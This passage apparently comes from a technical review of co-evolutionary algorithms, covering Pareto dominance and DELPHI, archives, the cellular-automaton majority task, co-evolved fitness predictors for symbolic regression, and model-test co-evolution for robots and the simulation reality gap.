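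The condition on the tests also excludes some problems. In the intransitive numbers game, (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) but (2, 1) loses to (−1, 2), even though (2, 1) is higher than (0, 0) on both numbers. A complete set of tests would still reproduce the dominance relations over all possible contests in that game, but those relations don't match the underlying numbers. Real problems can break the condition in the same way if a candidate can pass a test through a quirk unrelated to quality.

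Dominance also doesn't account for how common each case is. One program might fail on only one of 10,000 inputs, while another fails on half of them but handles that one correctly. Neither dominates the other, but anyone who cares about average performance would still pick the first. Justifying that choice requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs.

### DELPHI and the need for an archive

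De Jong and Pollack built an algorithm called DELPHI on this theorem. In their experiments it held 50 candidates and 50 tests, and each generation went as follows:

1. Make 50 new candidates and 50 new tests by mutation.
2. Run every candidate on every test and record which distinctions each test makes.
3. Replace a test with its own offspring only if the offspring makes all the same distinctions and at least one more.
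4. Replace a candidate with a new one only if the new one does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

Only a test's own offspring can replace it, so a successful test of the first number can't replace an unrelated test of the second.

The hardest trial was compare-on-one with five numbers. Each mutation changed two of the numbers by random amounts between −0.15 and +0.05, so only a quarter of the changes were increases. Of the mutations that raised one number, 86% lowered another, usually by more. De Jong and Pollack averaged 100 runs of each method and found that only DELPHI and one variant kept improving on all five numbers. Both let a test be replaced only by its own offspring. Two other methods also rewarded tests for distinguishing between candidates but let the tests compete more freely, and their candidates over-specialized and even got worse. The search had to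 keep different kinds of test as well as reward informative ones.

Even so, DELPHI can discard a test that is needed later. Once every candidate has a first number of at least 3, the test (3, 0) no longer distinguishes any candidates, and any offspring test that distinguishes even two of them can replace it. If a later candidate's first number falls to 2, there may be no test left to detect the drop. An archive avoids this by keeping old tests, along with the candidates that justify keeping them.

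Earlier archives guaranteed progress only in limited cases, or accepted new entries so rarely that the search could stall. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong presents an archive that can accept any detectable improvement and never gets worse, even when candidates and tests are quite different in kind. The guarantee depends on a sufficiently varied supply of new candidates and tests, and Yo and de Jong note that nobody has put a limit on how long progress might take. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) add that such guarantees usually need an archive of unlimited size, so practical versions lack them.

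Testing against a large archive is also slow, since running 100 candidates on 10,000 stored tests takes a million runs per generation. In *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*, Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024) ran only some of the contests and estimated the rest from how close relatives had performed against each other. This saved a lot of computation on number games and sorting networks, among other problems, especially early in a run.

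### The majority task

A harder problem starts with a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with the two ends joined. At each step, every cell's new value depends on its current value and those of the three cells on each side. A candidate is a rule that gives the new value for each of the 128 possible patterns of seven cells. After 320 steps, every cell should hold a 1 if ones were in the majority at the start, and a 0 otherwise. This is difficult because no cell has access to the total number of ones. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no rule of this general kind works for every row of every length.

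There are 2^149 possible rows, too many to try, so researchers estimate a rule's true performance from a large sample of rows filled by coin tosses. Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, describe three kinds of rule that usually appear in order during a search:

- Default rules always give the same answer and are right about half the time.
- Block-expanding rules give one answer unless the row contains a long enough block of the opposite digit, which then spreads over the whole row. They are right 55 to 72% of the time.
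- Particle rules rely on larger patterns that move along the row and interact, and they are right at least 72% of the time.

Adversarial scoring pushes the tests in this task towards rows with 74 or 75 ones, because a rule is most likely to fail when the ones and zeros are almost equal in number. Changing one cell turns a row with 74 ones into a row with 75 and reverses the correct answer, so any rule that gives both rows the same answer fails one of them.

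If most tests have 74 ones, a rule that always answers "zeros" passes all of those and can beat a particle rule that is right 80% of the time overall but is less accurate on near-ties. Once such default rules take over, tests with 75 ones defeat them all and spread. Rules that always answer "ones" then take over, and the cycle repeats. Pagie and Mitchell report that earlier co-evolutionary searches on this task generally showed this oscillation.

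Paredis (1997), in *Coevolving Cellular Automata*, avoided it by generating tests at random instead of evolving them. Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, kept evolving the tests but limited their selection according to what the current rules could manage. Their best rule was right 86% of the time, then the highest known figure. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later found a few thousand better rules. In earlier studies, between 0 and 40% of runs found a particle rule. A much larger share of Juillé and Pollack's runs did, but each run used orders of magnitude more computation.

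Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 rules and 900 tests on a grid. They ran each rule on the nine tests nearest to it, and scored each test against one rule. A test scored zero if the rule passed. If the rule failed, the test's score was the distance between its share of ones and one half. A test with 60 ones that the rule failed therefore scored 29 times as much as one with 74, so the scoring favored tests that were not near-ties.

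They compared this method with two others, running each 100 times for 5,000 generations. One drew new random tests every generation. The other evolved only the proportion of ones in each test and placed those ones at random each time.

| Source of tests | Runs that found a particle rule | Average of the best particle rules |
|---|---|---|
| New random rows | 2 of 100 | not reported |
| Evolved share of ones, random placement | 23 of 100 | 0.80 |
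| Fully evolved rows | 86 of 100 | 0.76 |

The random rows were easier than the coin-toss rows used to measure true performance, because every share of ones from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Only about 1.3% of the random rows had 74 or 75 ones, compared with 13% of the coin-toss rows, and block-expanding rules do fairly well on lopsided rows. The success rate of 2 runs in 100 may therefore reflect this choice of distribution as much as random testing in general. When the tests could evolve their share of ones, they gradually became harder, and success rose to 23%.

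The further rise to 86% came from evolving the exact arrangement of the digits. While block-expanding rules dominated, many tests contained what Pagie and Mitchell call deceptive blocks, such as a long run of ones in a test that is mostly zeros. Block-expanding rules fail on these tests, so selection favoured other kinds of rule.

The evolved rows may also have made the final rules less general, which would explain why the fully evolved version has the lower average. In a run that Pagie and Mitchell examined closely, rules did worse on evolved rows than on random rows with the same number of ones, so the tests were still exploiting particular weaknesses. The difference in averages is weaker evidence, because each average includes only successful runs, which may have been unusually good in the version that succeeded 23 times.

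Williams found a similar gap on another task, approximating a mathematical function. Co-evolution found an acceptable formula in 78% of runs, while standard evolution never did. Williams suspected that evolving the tests helped by keeping the candidates varied as well as by targeting their weaknesses. Pagie and Mitchell also saw more variety under co-evolution, but couldn't tell whether it caused the success or was a side effect.

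### Measuring whether scores follow true performance

A search can succeed for several reasons, so its final result doesn't show how accurate its scores were along the way. Yo and de Jong measured accuracy directly using objective fitness correlation, the correlation between the candidates' scores during the search and their true scores. In the earlier example with four candidates, if a candidate's true score is the sum of its two numbers, the tests (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a correlation of 1, while (3, 0) and (5, 0) give 0.85. Using only (9, 0) gives no correlation, because every candidate scores zero.

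Yo and de Jong shrank the majority task to nine cells, which leaves just 512 possible rows, so they could compute every rule's true score exactly. They evolved 100 rules against 64 tests and compared four ways of scoring both sides:

- the plain average score, which for tests is ordinary adversarial scoring;
- a weighted score, which gives more credit for beating a stronger opponent;
- average informativeness, which combines the average score with the number of distinctions;
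- weighted informativeness, which does the same but gives more credit for rare distinctions.

Weighted informativeness had the highest correlation and produced the best rules. It improved as fast per generation as a search that ran every rule on all 512 rows, but used an eighth as many tests. For the same total number of tests, all four co-evolutionary versions beat that full search. Correlations started high, because the first random tests were a fair sample of all rows, and fell as the tests evolved. In single runs they sometimes became negative, so better rules tended to get lower scores.

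Both informativeness methods gave distinctions a weight of 0.3 and the average score a weight of 0.7. The experiment therefore supports adding some informativeness to adversarial scoring, but not replacing adversarial scoring with it. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest, some of which are below 10^−60. Yo and de Jong ran each method ten times and compared the averages generation by generation, but successive generations of the same runs are not independent observations.

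The results were less clear on a second problem, in which programs had to decide whether six binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Weighted informativeness was still the best of the four, but the search that used every possible test did better than all of them. The correlations showed no clear pattern. Yo and de Jong suggest that using the same settings for both populations worked badly here because the candidates were tree-shaped programs and the tests were strings of digits.

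### Co-evolution against random resampling

Random resampling is a hard baseline for co-evolution to beat because it is simple and gives an unbiased estimate of average performance. Jaśkowski and colleagues compared the two on the board game Othello, after Chong and colleagues had found that random opponents worked better. Each candidate was a list of 64 weights, one per square, which a program used to judge the board after each possible move. The opponents, which served as the tests, were players of the same kind.

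The researchers compared five methods. The first scored candidates against 50 new random players every generation. The second had the candidates play each other. The third evolved a separate population of opponents and scored those opponents by weighted informativeness. The last two replaced half of the evolved opponents with random ones. Each method had 120 runs of a million games each. The researchers then tested the final players against a large sample of random players and in a tournament between the five methods.

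| Opponents used in the search | Score against random players | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Separate population plus random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Each other plus random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Each other | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate population | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Against random players, both purely co-evolutionary methods did clearly worse than random resampling, and weighted informativeness did not narrow the gap. This measure favors random resampling because the test opponents come from the same source as the ones used in its search. In the majority task, the random tests came from a different and easier source than the rows that measured true performance, which probably explains part of why random testing did so much worse there than here.

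The tournament gave a different order because its opponents were much stronger. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 random players, and none scored as high as 80% against other random players. A search that uses only random opponents therefore almost never tests its candidates against opponents as good as they are. When they grouped opponents by strength, the players from random resampling did well against the weak ones but fell behind both mixed methods against the strongest.

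Adding random players improved both forms of co-evolution on both measures. This puzzled Jaśkowski and colleagues, because most random players are too weak to challenge a well-evolved candidate. They suggest that random opponents may stop candidates from losing old skills, which is also the purpose of an archive. The best of the five methods depends on which opponents the player will face, and they say this is usually hard to know in advance.

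## Formulas fitted to data: tests scored by how well they predict the full score

Adversarial and informativeness scoring judge a test only by how the current candidates do on it. Predictive scoring also checks that result against a more trusted measurement. It originated in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data points.

Ordinary curve fitting starts from a fixed form, such as y = ax + b, and adjusts the numbers a and b. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. A candidate formula combines parts such as x, addition, division and sine, and a mutation might change x² − x into x² − x³. Each data point is a test case in which the formula gets a value of x and should return something close to the measured y. A common score is the share of points where the formula's output is within a set tolerance of the measured y.

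Scoring takes most of the computing time. *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Drahošová, 2017) cites 36 problems solved with the computer scientist John Koza's methods for evolving programs, which took an average of 129 generations and 82 hours with populations averaging 3.35 million candidates. A search could save much of this time by scoring formulas on only a few data points, but the formulas could then overfit those points. *Co-evolving an effective fitness sample* (2002) compared random selection of the points with two ways of evolving them.

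### Formulas, predictors and trainers

Schmidt and Lipson (2006), in *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations*, evolved what they called fitness predictors, which estimate a candidate's true score with little computation. In symbolic regression, a predictor can be a short list of data points, and a formula's score on those points estimates its score on the full data set. They trained the predictors to tell good formulas from bad ones.

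The fuller version, which Schmidt and Lipson (2008) describe in *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*, has three populations, with 128, 8 and 10 members. One contains formulas and another contains predictors. The third contains trainers, which are formulas whose exact score on the full data set the search has computed. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the exact scores of a few formulas and make them the first trainers.
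2. Have each predictor estimate the trainers' scores, and compare the estimates with the exact scores.
3. Use the predictor with the smallest average error to score every formula in the population, and select and mutate the formulas on that basis.
4. From time to time, make one of the current formulas a trainer, which means computing its exact score.
5. Select and vary the predictors using the updated trainers, and go back to step 3.

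Šikulová and Sekanina (2012), in *Coevolution in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, write out the scores for a version that counts hits, meaning points on which a formula comes within the tolerance. With k points in the full data set, m points in predictor P and u trainers,

exact score of a formula = hits on the full data set / k,

predicted score of a formula = hits on P's points / m,

error of P = (1/u) × the sum over all trainers of |exact score − predicted score|.

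The rule for choosing new trainers varies between versions. In *Adaptive Fitness Predictors in Coevolutionary Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Drahosova, Sekanina and Wiglasz add the best formula of the current generation whenever its predicted score improves on the previous best, and drop the oldest trainer to make room. Šikulová and Sekanina also reserve some places for random formulas, so that the trainers don't all resemble the current population.

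### One round by hand

Suppose the data set has ten points. Predictor P contains points 1 to 4 and predictor Q contains points 5 to 8. Trainers A, B and C have 8, 5 and 4 hits on the full set.

| Trainer | Exact score | Predicted by P | P's error | Predicted by Q | Q's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
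| Average | | | 0.23 | | 0.05 |

Q has the smaller average error, so it survives and scores the whole population. The other two rules would have kept P. Adversarial scoring favors P because the trainers miss 8 of their 12 chances on P's points and 5 of 12 on Q's. Counting separated pairs also favors P, because P gives the three trainers three different scores, while Q ties B with C.

Once Q does the scoring, formulas that fit its four points have an advantage. Suppose a new formula D hits all four, two of P's points, and neither of the two points outside both sets. Its predicted score is 1.00, the best so far, but its exact score is only 0.60. Under the rule that Drahosova and colleagues use, D becomes a trainer and replaces the oldest one, C. Q overestimates D by 0.40, which raises Q's average error to 0.15. P is off by only 0.10 on D, which lowers P's average error to 0.13, so P takes over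 the scoring. It gives A 0.75, D 0.50 and B 0.25, which is the right order.

A formula that exploits the current predictor rises to the top of the population and becomes a trainer. Its exact score then counts against that predictor, which protects the search against overfitting the subset. This protection takes time to work, and D's offspring can spread while Q is still the current predictor. Drahosova and colleagues therefore keep the formula with the best exact score seen so far and return it at the end of the search.

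### How much computation predictors save

Schmidt and Lipson (2008) report that co-evolved predictors scaled well with the complexity of randomly generated test problems, and that the search found solutions more reliably. The formulas also had less bloat, which is growth in length that doesn't make a formula better. This may be because a term that only improves the fit at one data point doesn't improve the formula's score while the predictor leaves that point out. Schmidt and Lipson later used the method in Eureqa, a program for finding equations in experimental data.

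In their own version, Šikulová and Sekanina used Cartesian genetic programming, which encodes a formula as a network of simple operations, to try to recover five known formulas from 200 evenly spaced points each. They used 8 trainers and 32 predictors, with 12 points in each predictor. The predictors went through one generation for every 100 generations of formulas, because changing them faster didn't help the search converge. A run succeeded if it found a formula that hit 97% of the 200 points.

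Over 50 runs per formula, the search with predictors always succeeded. The ordinary search, which scored every formula on all 200 points, failed in 22%, 20% and 76% of runs on the three harder formulas. In the median run, predictors reduced the number of times the search ran a formula on a data point by a factor of 5 to 22. Running time fell by less, a factor of 2.0 to 5.5. These times exclude the more than 100,000 runs Šikulová and Sekanina made to choose the settings, such as the 12 points per predictor.

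Reducing the computation needed for scoring may not be the only benefit, and a later experiment by Drahosova and colleagues helps to identify other effects. They used the same five formulas and compared the ordinary search with three versions that needed less computation. One scored formulas on a fixed set of 12 random points. The other two evolved the points, one with 12 per predictor and the other with a number that changed during the run. The table gives the share of 100 runs that found a formula with hits on at least 96% of the data.

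| Formula to recover | All 200 points | 12 random points | 12 evolved points | Evolved points, changing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x³ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| e^\|x\| sin x | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x² e^(sin x) + x + sin(π/x³) | 91% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| e^(−x) x³ sin x cos x (sin² x cos x − 1) | 5% | 0% | 33% | 94% |
| 10/((x − 3)² + 5) | 27% | 3% | 43% | 100% |

Twelve random points were enough for the two easy formulas but did worse than the full data on the other three. On those three, 12 points chosen by evolution did better than the full data. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from choosing the points well and how much from changing them during the search, because none of the four versions drew new random points as the search went on. Drawing new random points is a simple method that was hard to beat in the Othello experiments.

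One possible reason 12 evolved points could do better than all 200 is that scoring on fewer points takes less computation, so a search can run for more generations. On the last two formulas, successful runs with 12 evolved points took between two and three times as many generations as successful runs on the full data. But extra generations can't explain the result for the last formula when the number of points changed, because every run succeeded and the median number of generations was lower than for the ordinary search. A changing score may also help the population leave a local optimum, as Hillis's parasites did.

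Success rates depend heavily on details of the experiment, so the comparisons within each paper are more informative than the rates. On the fourth formula, the ordinary search succeeded in 80% of runs in the 2012 paper and 5% in the later one. The search with 12 evolved points fell from 100% to 33%. Both rates dropped even though the later paper accepted slightly less accurate formulas.

### Which points the predictors choose

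Wiglasz and Drahosova (2016), in *Plastic Fitness Predictors Coevolved with Cartesian Programs*, recorded which data points the best predictors contained. For the two easy formulas, the points were concentrated at peaks and valleys in the curve. For the other three, they were spread across the whole range. Wiglasz and Drahosova explain that a predictor with only difficult points would underestimate most formulas and so have a large error. Under Hillis's rule, such a test set would score very well. Predictive scoring favors a mixture of points that are easy and difficult for the current formulas.

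Repairing a formula raises its score less on such a mixture of tests than repairing a sorting network did against Hillis's parasites, but the scores stay close to the full scores. Yo and de Jong's objective fitness correlation measured a similar agreement after the fact, whereas here the search selects tests for it.

### Predicting ranks, and choosing trainers

When a search keeps the better of two formulas, only their order matters, so a predictor that scores every formula 0.3 too low would lead to the same choices as the full score. In the worked example, P put A, B and C in the right order from the start, while Q couldn't separate B from C. The search still selected Q because its predictions were closer to the full scores. Rank predictors avoid this problem by estimating the order of the formulas instead of their scores.

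Ly and Lipson (2011), in *Trainer selection strategies for coevolving rank predictors*, kept this kind of predictor and varied how the search chooses trainers, which they say earlier work had often treated as an afterthought. They compared four strategies on hundreds of symbolic regression problems of varying complexity. The best strategy added the formula with the highest rank variance, meaning the one whose rank the predictors disagreed about most. It needed between a tenth and a quarter of the computation of the other three for similar rates of convergence.

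If two predictors both rank a formula third, its exact score can't show which predictor is better. If one ranks it first and the other ranks it last, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the exact score will help to show which. Trainers are tests for the predictors, so Ly and Lipson's rule amounts to informativeness scoring applied one level up. It is safer there than for ordinary tests, because when a trainer separates two predictors, its exact score settles which of them is right, whereas a test that separates two candidates doesn't show that the one that passed is better.

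### How many points a predictor needs

The best size for a predictor varies by task, and finding it by trial and error can take more computation than the predictor saves. Drahosova and colleagues found large differences when they evolved image filters, small programs that compute each pixel of a cleaned-up image from a block of nine pixels in the noisy one. For one kind of noise at three intensities, the best fixed-size predictors contained 5%, 2% and 1% of the pixels. For another kind, the best contained 20%.

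Their method adjusts the size during the run. For the five formulas, it starts with 5 points and updates the number whenever the best predicted score improves, or after 5,000 generations without an update. The update applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If the best formula's predicted score is more than 2.7 times its exact score, increase the size by 20%.
- If its exact score has barely changed, reduce the size by 10%.
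- If its exact score has fallen, reduce the size by 4%.
- If its exact score is rising slowly, increase the size by 7%.
- If its exact score is rising quickly, leave the size alone.

The second rule makes the scores less reliable when the search is stuck. Drahosova and colleagues reason that the population has probably reached a local optimum and that a less accurate predictor gives it a better chance of escaping. They expect the exact score to fall for a while as the population escapes, so they shrink the predictor further at that stage.

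The first rule is meant to prevent overfitting, but it is quite permissive. A predicted score can't exceed 1, so it can be more than 2.7 times the exact score only if the exact score is below about 0.37. A formula that hits all of the predictor's points but only half of the data would not trigger the rule. Most of the protection against overfitting in this version must therefore come from the trainers.

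The changing size gave the best success rates on the five formulas. Compared with the ordinary search, it cut the median running time by a factor of about 55 on the easiest formula, but only by about 1.6 on the fourth. Results for the filters were more mixed. With mild noise of the first kind, the changing size was 2.4 times as fast as the ordinary search, while the best fixed size was 6.4 times as fast. For detecting edges, the changing size was 10.6 times as fast and the best fixed size 6.4 times. These figures exclude the many extra runs needed to find the fixed sizes.

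### What the full data set cannot reveal

The distance between a formula's predicted score and its true performance has two parts:

predicted − true = (predicted − exact) + (exact − true).

Selecting predictors by their error on the trainers reduces the first part but has no effect on the second, because even a perfect predictor only reproduces the score on the full data set, including any overfitting to it.

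The easiest of the five formulas gives a simple example. Its data points are 0.1 apart, from x = −10 to x = 10. The formula

x² − x³ + 100 sin(10πx)

agrees exactly with x² − x³ at every one of these points, because sin(10πx) is zero whenever x is a multiple of 0.1. Halfway between neighboring points, it is wrong by 100. Its exact score is 1, and every possible predictor gives it a score of 1, so every predictor has an error of zero on it. However long the predictors evolve, they can't detect the fault.

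A search is unlikely to find this particular formula. With real measurements, the more common risk is a long formula whose extra terms fit the random errors in the data. This can't happen on the five standard problems, because their data points come from known formulas without added noise. If predictors reduce bloat, as Schmidt and Lipson found, they may also reduce this kind of overfitting, since shorter formulas have fewer terms that can fit the errors. That would be a side effect, because the predictor's score doesn't reward it.

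The image filters offer a better check. Drahosova and colleagues evolved each filter on a single picture of 65,536 pixels and then tried it on 12 other pictures with the same type of noise. Filters evolved with predictors, which used only a few percent of the pixels, cleaned the new pictures about as well as filters evolved on every pixel, but no better. This is what one would expect if the predictors approximate the full score.

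Rare failures cause a different problem, which arises even when the full data set contains every case that matters. Suppose a digital circuit has 16 inputs and gives the wrong output for one of the 65,536 possible input patterns. Its exact score is 0.99998. A predictor with 12 patterns, including the one that fails, gives the circuit a score of 11/12, or about 0.92, so its error is 0.08. A predictor without that pattern gives the circuit a score of 1, so its error is 0.00002. Predictive scoring therefore removes the one test that exposes the fault, whereas adversarial scoring would have kept it. Šikulová and Sekanina note that earlier researchers failed to get correctly working circuits by testing only a subset of the input patterns. Checking the final circuit on every pattern will reveal the fault, but the predictor doesn't help the search repair it.

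### A different reference

To measure performance on unseen cases, the search would have to replace the trainers' exact scores with their scores on cases outside the data set. A predictor's error would be the average difference between its estimates and those new scores. The new cases should come from the range where people will use the formula. If they will use it for values of x up to 20, new points between −10 and 10 would reveal the sine term but not errors above 10.

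The reference can be a score that a computer can't calculate. Schmidt and Lipson (2006) also evolved pen-stroke drawings to match a user's preferences, with no formula for the true score. The predictors learned to model these preferences from fewer than ten prompts to the user. Later systems use slow measurements from real operation as the reference for fast evaluators written by language models.

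The predictors, as well as the reference, need access to new points or to some other kind of evidence that can reveal the fault. If only the reference used new points, the formula with the sine term would get a very low score as a trainer, but every predictor, still limited to the old data, would give it a score of 1. All the predictors would then have the same large error on that formula, so selection could not choose between them.

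Like any held-out set that a search uses repeatedly, the new cases would gradually lose their independence. They would lose it more slowly than if the search scored every formula on them, because they would influence the search only through the trainers' scores. The search would still need to replace the cases from time to time, and whoever runs it would need another set to measure the final formula.

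## Robot and driving controllers tested in simulation

The test people trust for a robot controller is a run on the real robot, but these runs are slow, and a bad controller can damage the machine. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, cite an experiment by Mahdavi and Bentley in which a search evolved new movements for a damaged robot directly on its hardware. The search needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to recover 72% of the robot's former ability. Most searches therefore score controllers in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and its surroundings would move.

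### How a controller exploits its simulator

Moshaiov and Zadok summarize two reasons, given by the roboticist Nick Jakobi, why no simulator is a perfect copy of the world. A simulator includes only some of the features that affect a robot, and it represents even those inaccurately. Suppose a simulated floor has too much grip. A gait that pushes hard against the floor then moves the simulated robot quickly, while the real robot's feet would slip. The search has only the simulated distance to go on, so it keeps the gait. For any one gait,

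simulated distance = real distance + the simulator's error for that gait.

Selecting the gait that travels farthest in simulation favors gaits whose distance the simulator greatly overestimates. More runs in the same simulator don't help, because a gait that depends on the simulator's extra grip benefits from it every time.

A common remedy for overfitting to the simulator is to add random noise to the simulated sensors, so that a controller that relies on exact readings loses its advantage. Sensor noise does not correct errors in the simulated physics, such as a floor with more grip than the real one.

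Bongard and Lipson evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, then moved them to a target robot with heavier body parts and delayed sensors. Over 50 runs, the distance walked fell by half on average. The target robot was also simulated, so the loss came entirely from the differences they introduced. In a separate trial, the target robot lacked one lower leg, and about 3,000 further evaluations on it recovered only about 70% of the lost performance.

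A controller can also exploit a scene that stays the same in every run. If every run starts in the same corner of the same maze, a fixed series of turns can reach the goal without using the sensors. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out that researchers usually score evolved controllers in only one or a few environments, which doesn't guarantee good performance in others. They found that a small set of training scenes quickly produced overfitted controllers.

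Moshaiov and Zadok evolved controllers in one maze and tested them in a very different one. Ordinary neural networks, which turn sensor readings directly into movements, failed in the new maze, but networks that first sorted the readings into groups of similar situations and then chose a movement for each group succeeded. The structure of the candidates can therefore limit overfitting even when the search uses a single scene. However, the experiment used only one pair of mazes, and a different layout could still produce situations that fit none of the groups.

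### Evolving models of the robot, and tests for the models

Comparing a simulator with the real robot can reveal its errors, but each comparison takes a physical trial. Bongard and Lipson's estimation-exploration algorithm chooses the trials by evolving two populations. One contains models of the robot, such as different guesses about its body. The other contains tests, such as movements for the robot to perform. In a simple form, the scores are

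error of a model = average difference between its predictions and the robot's measured responses, over all physical tests so far,

score of a test = how much the current models disagree about its outcome.

One cycle goes as follows:

1. Evolve the models to fit every physical result so far, keeping several good models that differ from one another.
2. Evolve tests by running them on those models, and pick the test that causes the most disagreement.
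3. Perform that test once on the real robot.
4. Add the result to the record and return to step 1.

Suppose the robot has performed one movement and tilted by 10 degrees. Three models fit this result about equally well, and the search could try either of two movements next.

| Movement | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Model C predicts | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, already performed | 9° | 10° | 11° | 2° |
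| Candidate test P | 4° | 5° | 4° | 1° |
| Candidate test Q | 2° | 9° | 16° | 14° |

The algorithm picks Q. If the robot then tilts by 14 degrees, the three models' errors on Q are 12, 5 and 2 degrees. Their average errors over both physical tests are 6.5, 2.5 and 1.5 degrees, so C now has the lowest average error, ahead of B, which had fitted the first movement perfectly. Test P would have taken just as much of the robot's time, but whatever its result, the three models' average errors would have been within one degree of each other.

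Scoring tests by how much the models disagree is a form of informativeness scoring, while the models are scored on how well they predict. A more trusted measurement then shows which models were right, as with Ly and Lipson's choice of trainers. Adversarial scoring would be impractical here, because the robot would have to perform each test to show how many models fail it. The search can calculate disagreement for thousands of tests without moving the robot.

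The fixed target also makes cycling less likely. A new model has to explain all the earlier results as well as the latest one, so the record of physical tests works as an archive. Disengagement can still occur when no model can explain a test result, because all the models then get similarly poor scores. In *‘Managed Challenge’ Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, Bongard and Lipson propose controlling the difficulty of the tests. One of their mechanisms is a "test bank", which sets hard tests aside until the models are accurate enough to explain them. Another searches for tests that cause less disagreement among the models.

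An error that all the models share is a harder problem. If every model assumes the same wrong amount of grip, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and a test that would expose the mistake scores no higher for it. Bongard and Lipson acknowledge that disagreement is useful only as far as the models differ. A test chosen for another reason may still expose the error by chance.

The method was first tested on a problem with a known answer, a hidden machine with ten internal states that accepted or rejected strings of ten binary digits. The test used 30 such machines, with 40 runs on each with three methods. One method evolved models using the machine's answers to all 1,024 strings. The other two received one answer at a time and chose the next string either at random or by disagreement among the models.

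For most of the machines, choosing strings by disagreement found a perfect model with less computation than using all the answers, and it needed only about 200 of them. Choosing strings at random always did worse than using the full set, so the benefit came from the choice of strings, not from asking in stages. When a machine accepted or rejected nearly every string, choosing by disagreement also found more of the rare answers than choosing at random.

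In the experiment with heavier body parts and delayed sensors, Bongard and Lipson gave each test, which was a controller, a different score: how far it made the simulated robot walk. They expected separate searches to find different gaits and so provide varied information without an explicit reward for disagreement. After about five cycles, the difference between simulated and target distances was no longer statistically significant. The algorithm estimated the sensor delays well but most of the body masses poorly, so a simulator can evidently predict how far a robot's evolved gaits will take it even when it is wrong about parts of the robot.

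### Sixteen movements on a physical robot

In 2006 the method ran on a real four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. The robot had to work out the shape of its own body from two tilt sensors. A model of the body could be any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees. In each cycle, the algorithm evolved 15 models and then looked for the movement for which the models' predicted sensor readings differed most.

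The robot performed 16 movements in each experiment. In one comparison method, all 16 were random and took place before any modeling began. In the other, modeling alternated with movements as in the full algorithm, but the movements were random. Each method was run in 30 experiments, with about 250,000 simulated trials per experiment. After the robot lost part of a leg, the experimenters ran all three methods again to see how well each could estimate the remaining length, which was 9.7 cm.

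| | Random movements, then modeling | Random movements, alternating with modeling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in leg length after damage | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Thirteen successes against seven or eight is weak evidence with only 30 runs each. The average errors are stronger evidence, since each advantage is at least four times its standard error. Alternating between movements and modeling made little difference by itself, as it had with the hidden machines.

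Even with chosen movements, more than half the runs got the body layout wrong, and a robot in real use couldn't check its model against a blueprint. The experimenters therefore also used disagreement between models to choose among runs, taking the best model from the run whose models agreed most. Runs with closer agreement tended to have more accurate models, though the rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.425.

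They then evolved 30 walking patterns on that model and tried each one on the real robot, without further physical trials to adjust them. The robot clearly tended to move forward, but showed no such tendency when it performed 30 random patterns. After the damage, the updated model also produced a gait that moved the robot forward.

The distances still didn't match the predictions exactly. The experimenters thought the most likely causes were friction and symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. The models varied only in the arrangement and size of the limbs, so choosing movements on which the models disagreed could improve the estimate of the robot's body but couldn't correct a mistake about friction.

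### Avoiding what the simulator gets wrong

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and learns a function that scores how well the simulator matches reality for a given candidate, based on a description of that candidate. For a walking robot, the description might include how often the feet leave the ground.

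The search learns this function by running some candidates both in simulation and on the real robot and comparing the results. It can then estimate the mismatch for other candidates without a physical trial, and select for a small mismatch as well as for a high simulated score. Three gaits with invented figures show the effect:

| Gait | Simulated distance | Predicted mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
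| Y | 2.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Z | 2.2 m | 1.0 m |

An ordinary search would choose X. If the search treats distance and mismatch as separate objectives, Y dominates Z because it is better on both. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so the search keeps both. Someone who needs a gait that will work on the real robot would try Y first. If the simulator overestimates X's distance by the full predicted mismatch, the real robot will cover 1.0 m with X. With Y, it will cover at least 2.2 m if the mismatch predicted for Y is right.

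Unlike the estimation-exploration algorithm, this approach can handle an error that no available model can represent. If gaits with a strong push keep slipping on the real floor, the function can learn to predict a large mismatch for them, even if nobody has identified friction as the cause. But the simulator remains wrong, so the search avoids those gaits without finding how to improve them. The approach also penalizes a mismatch in either direction, even when a gait goes farther in reality than in simulation.

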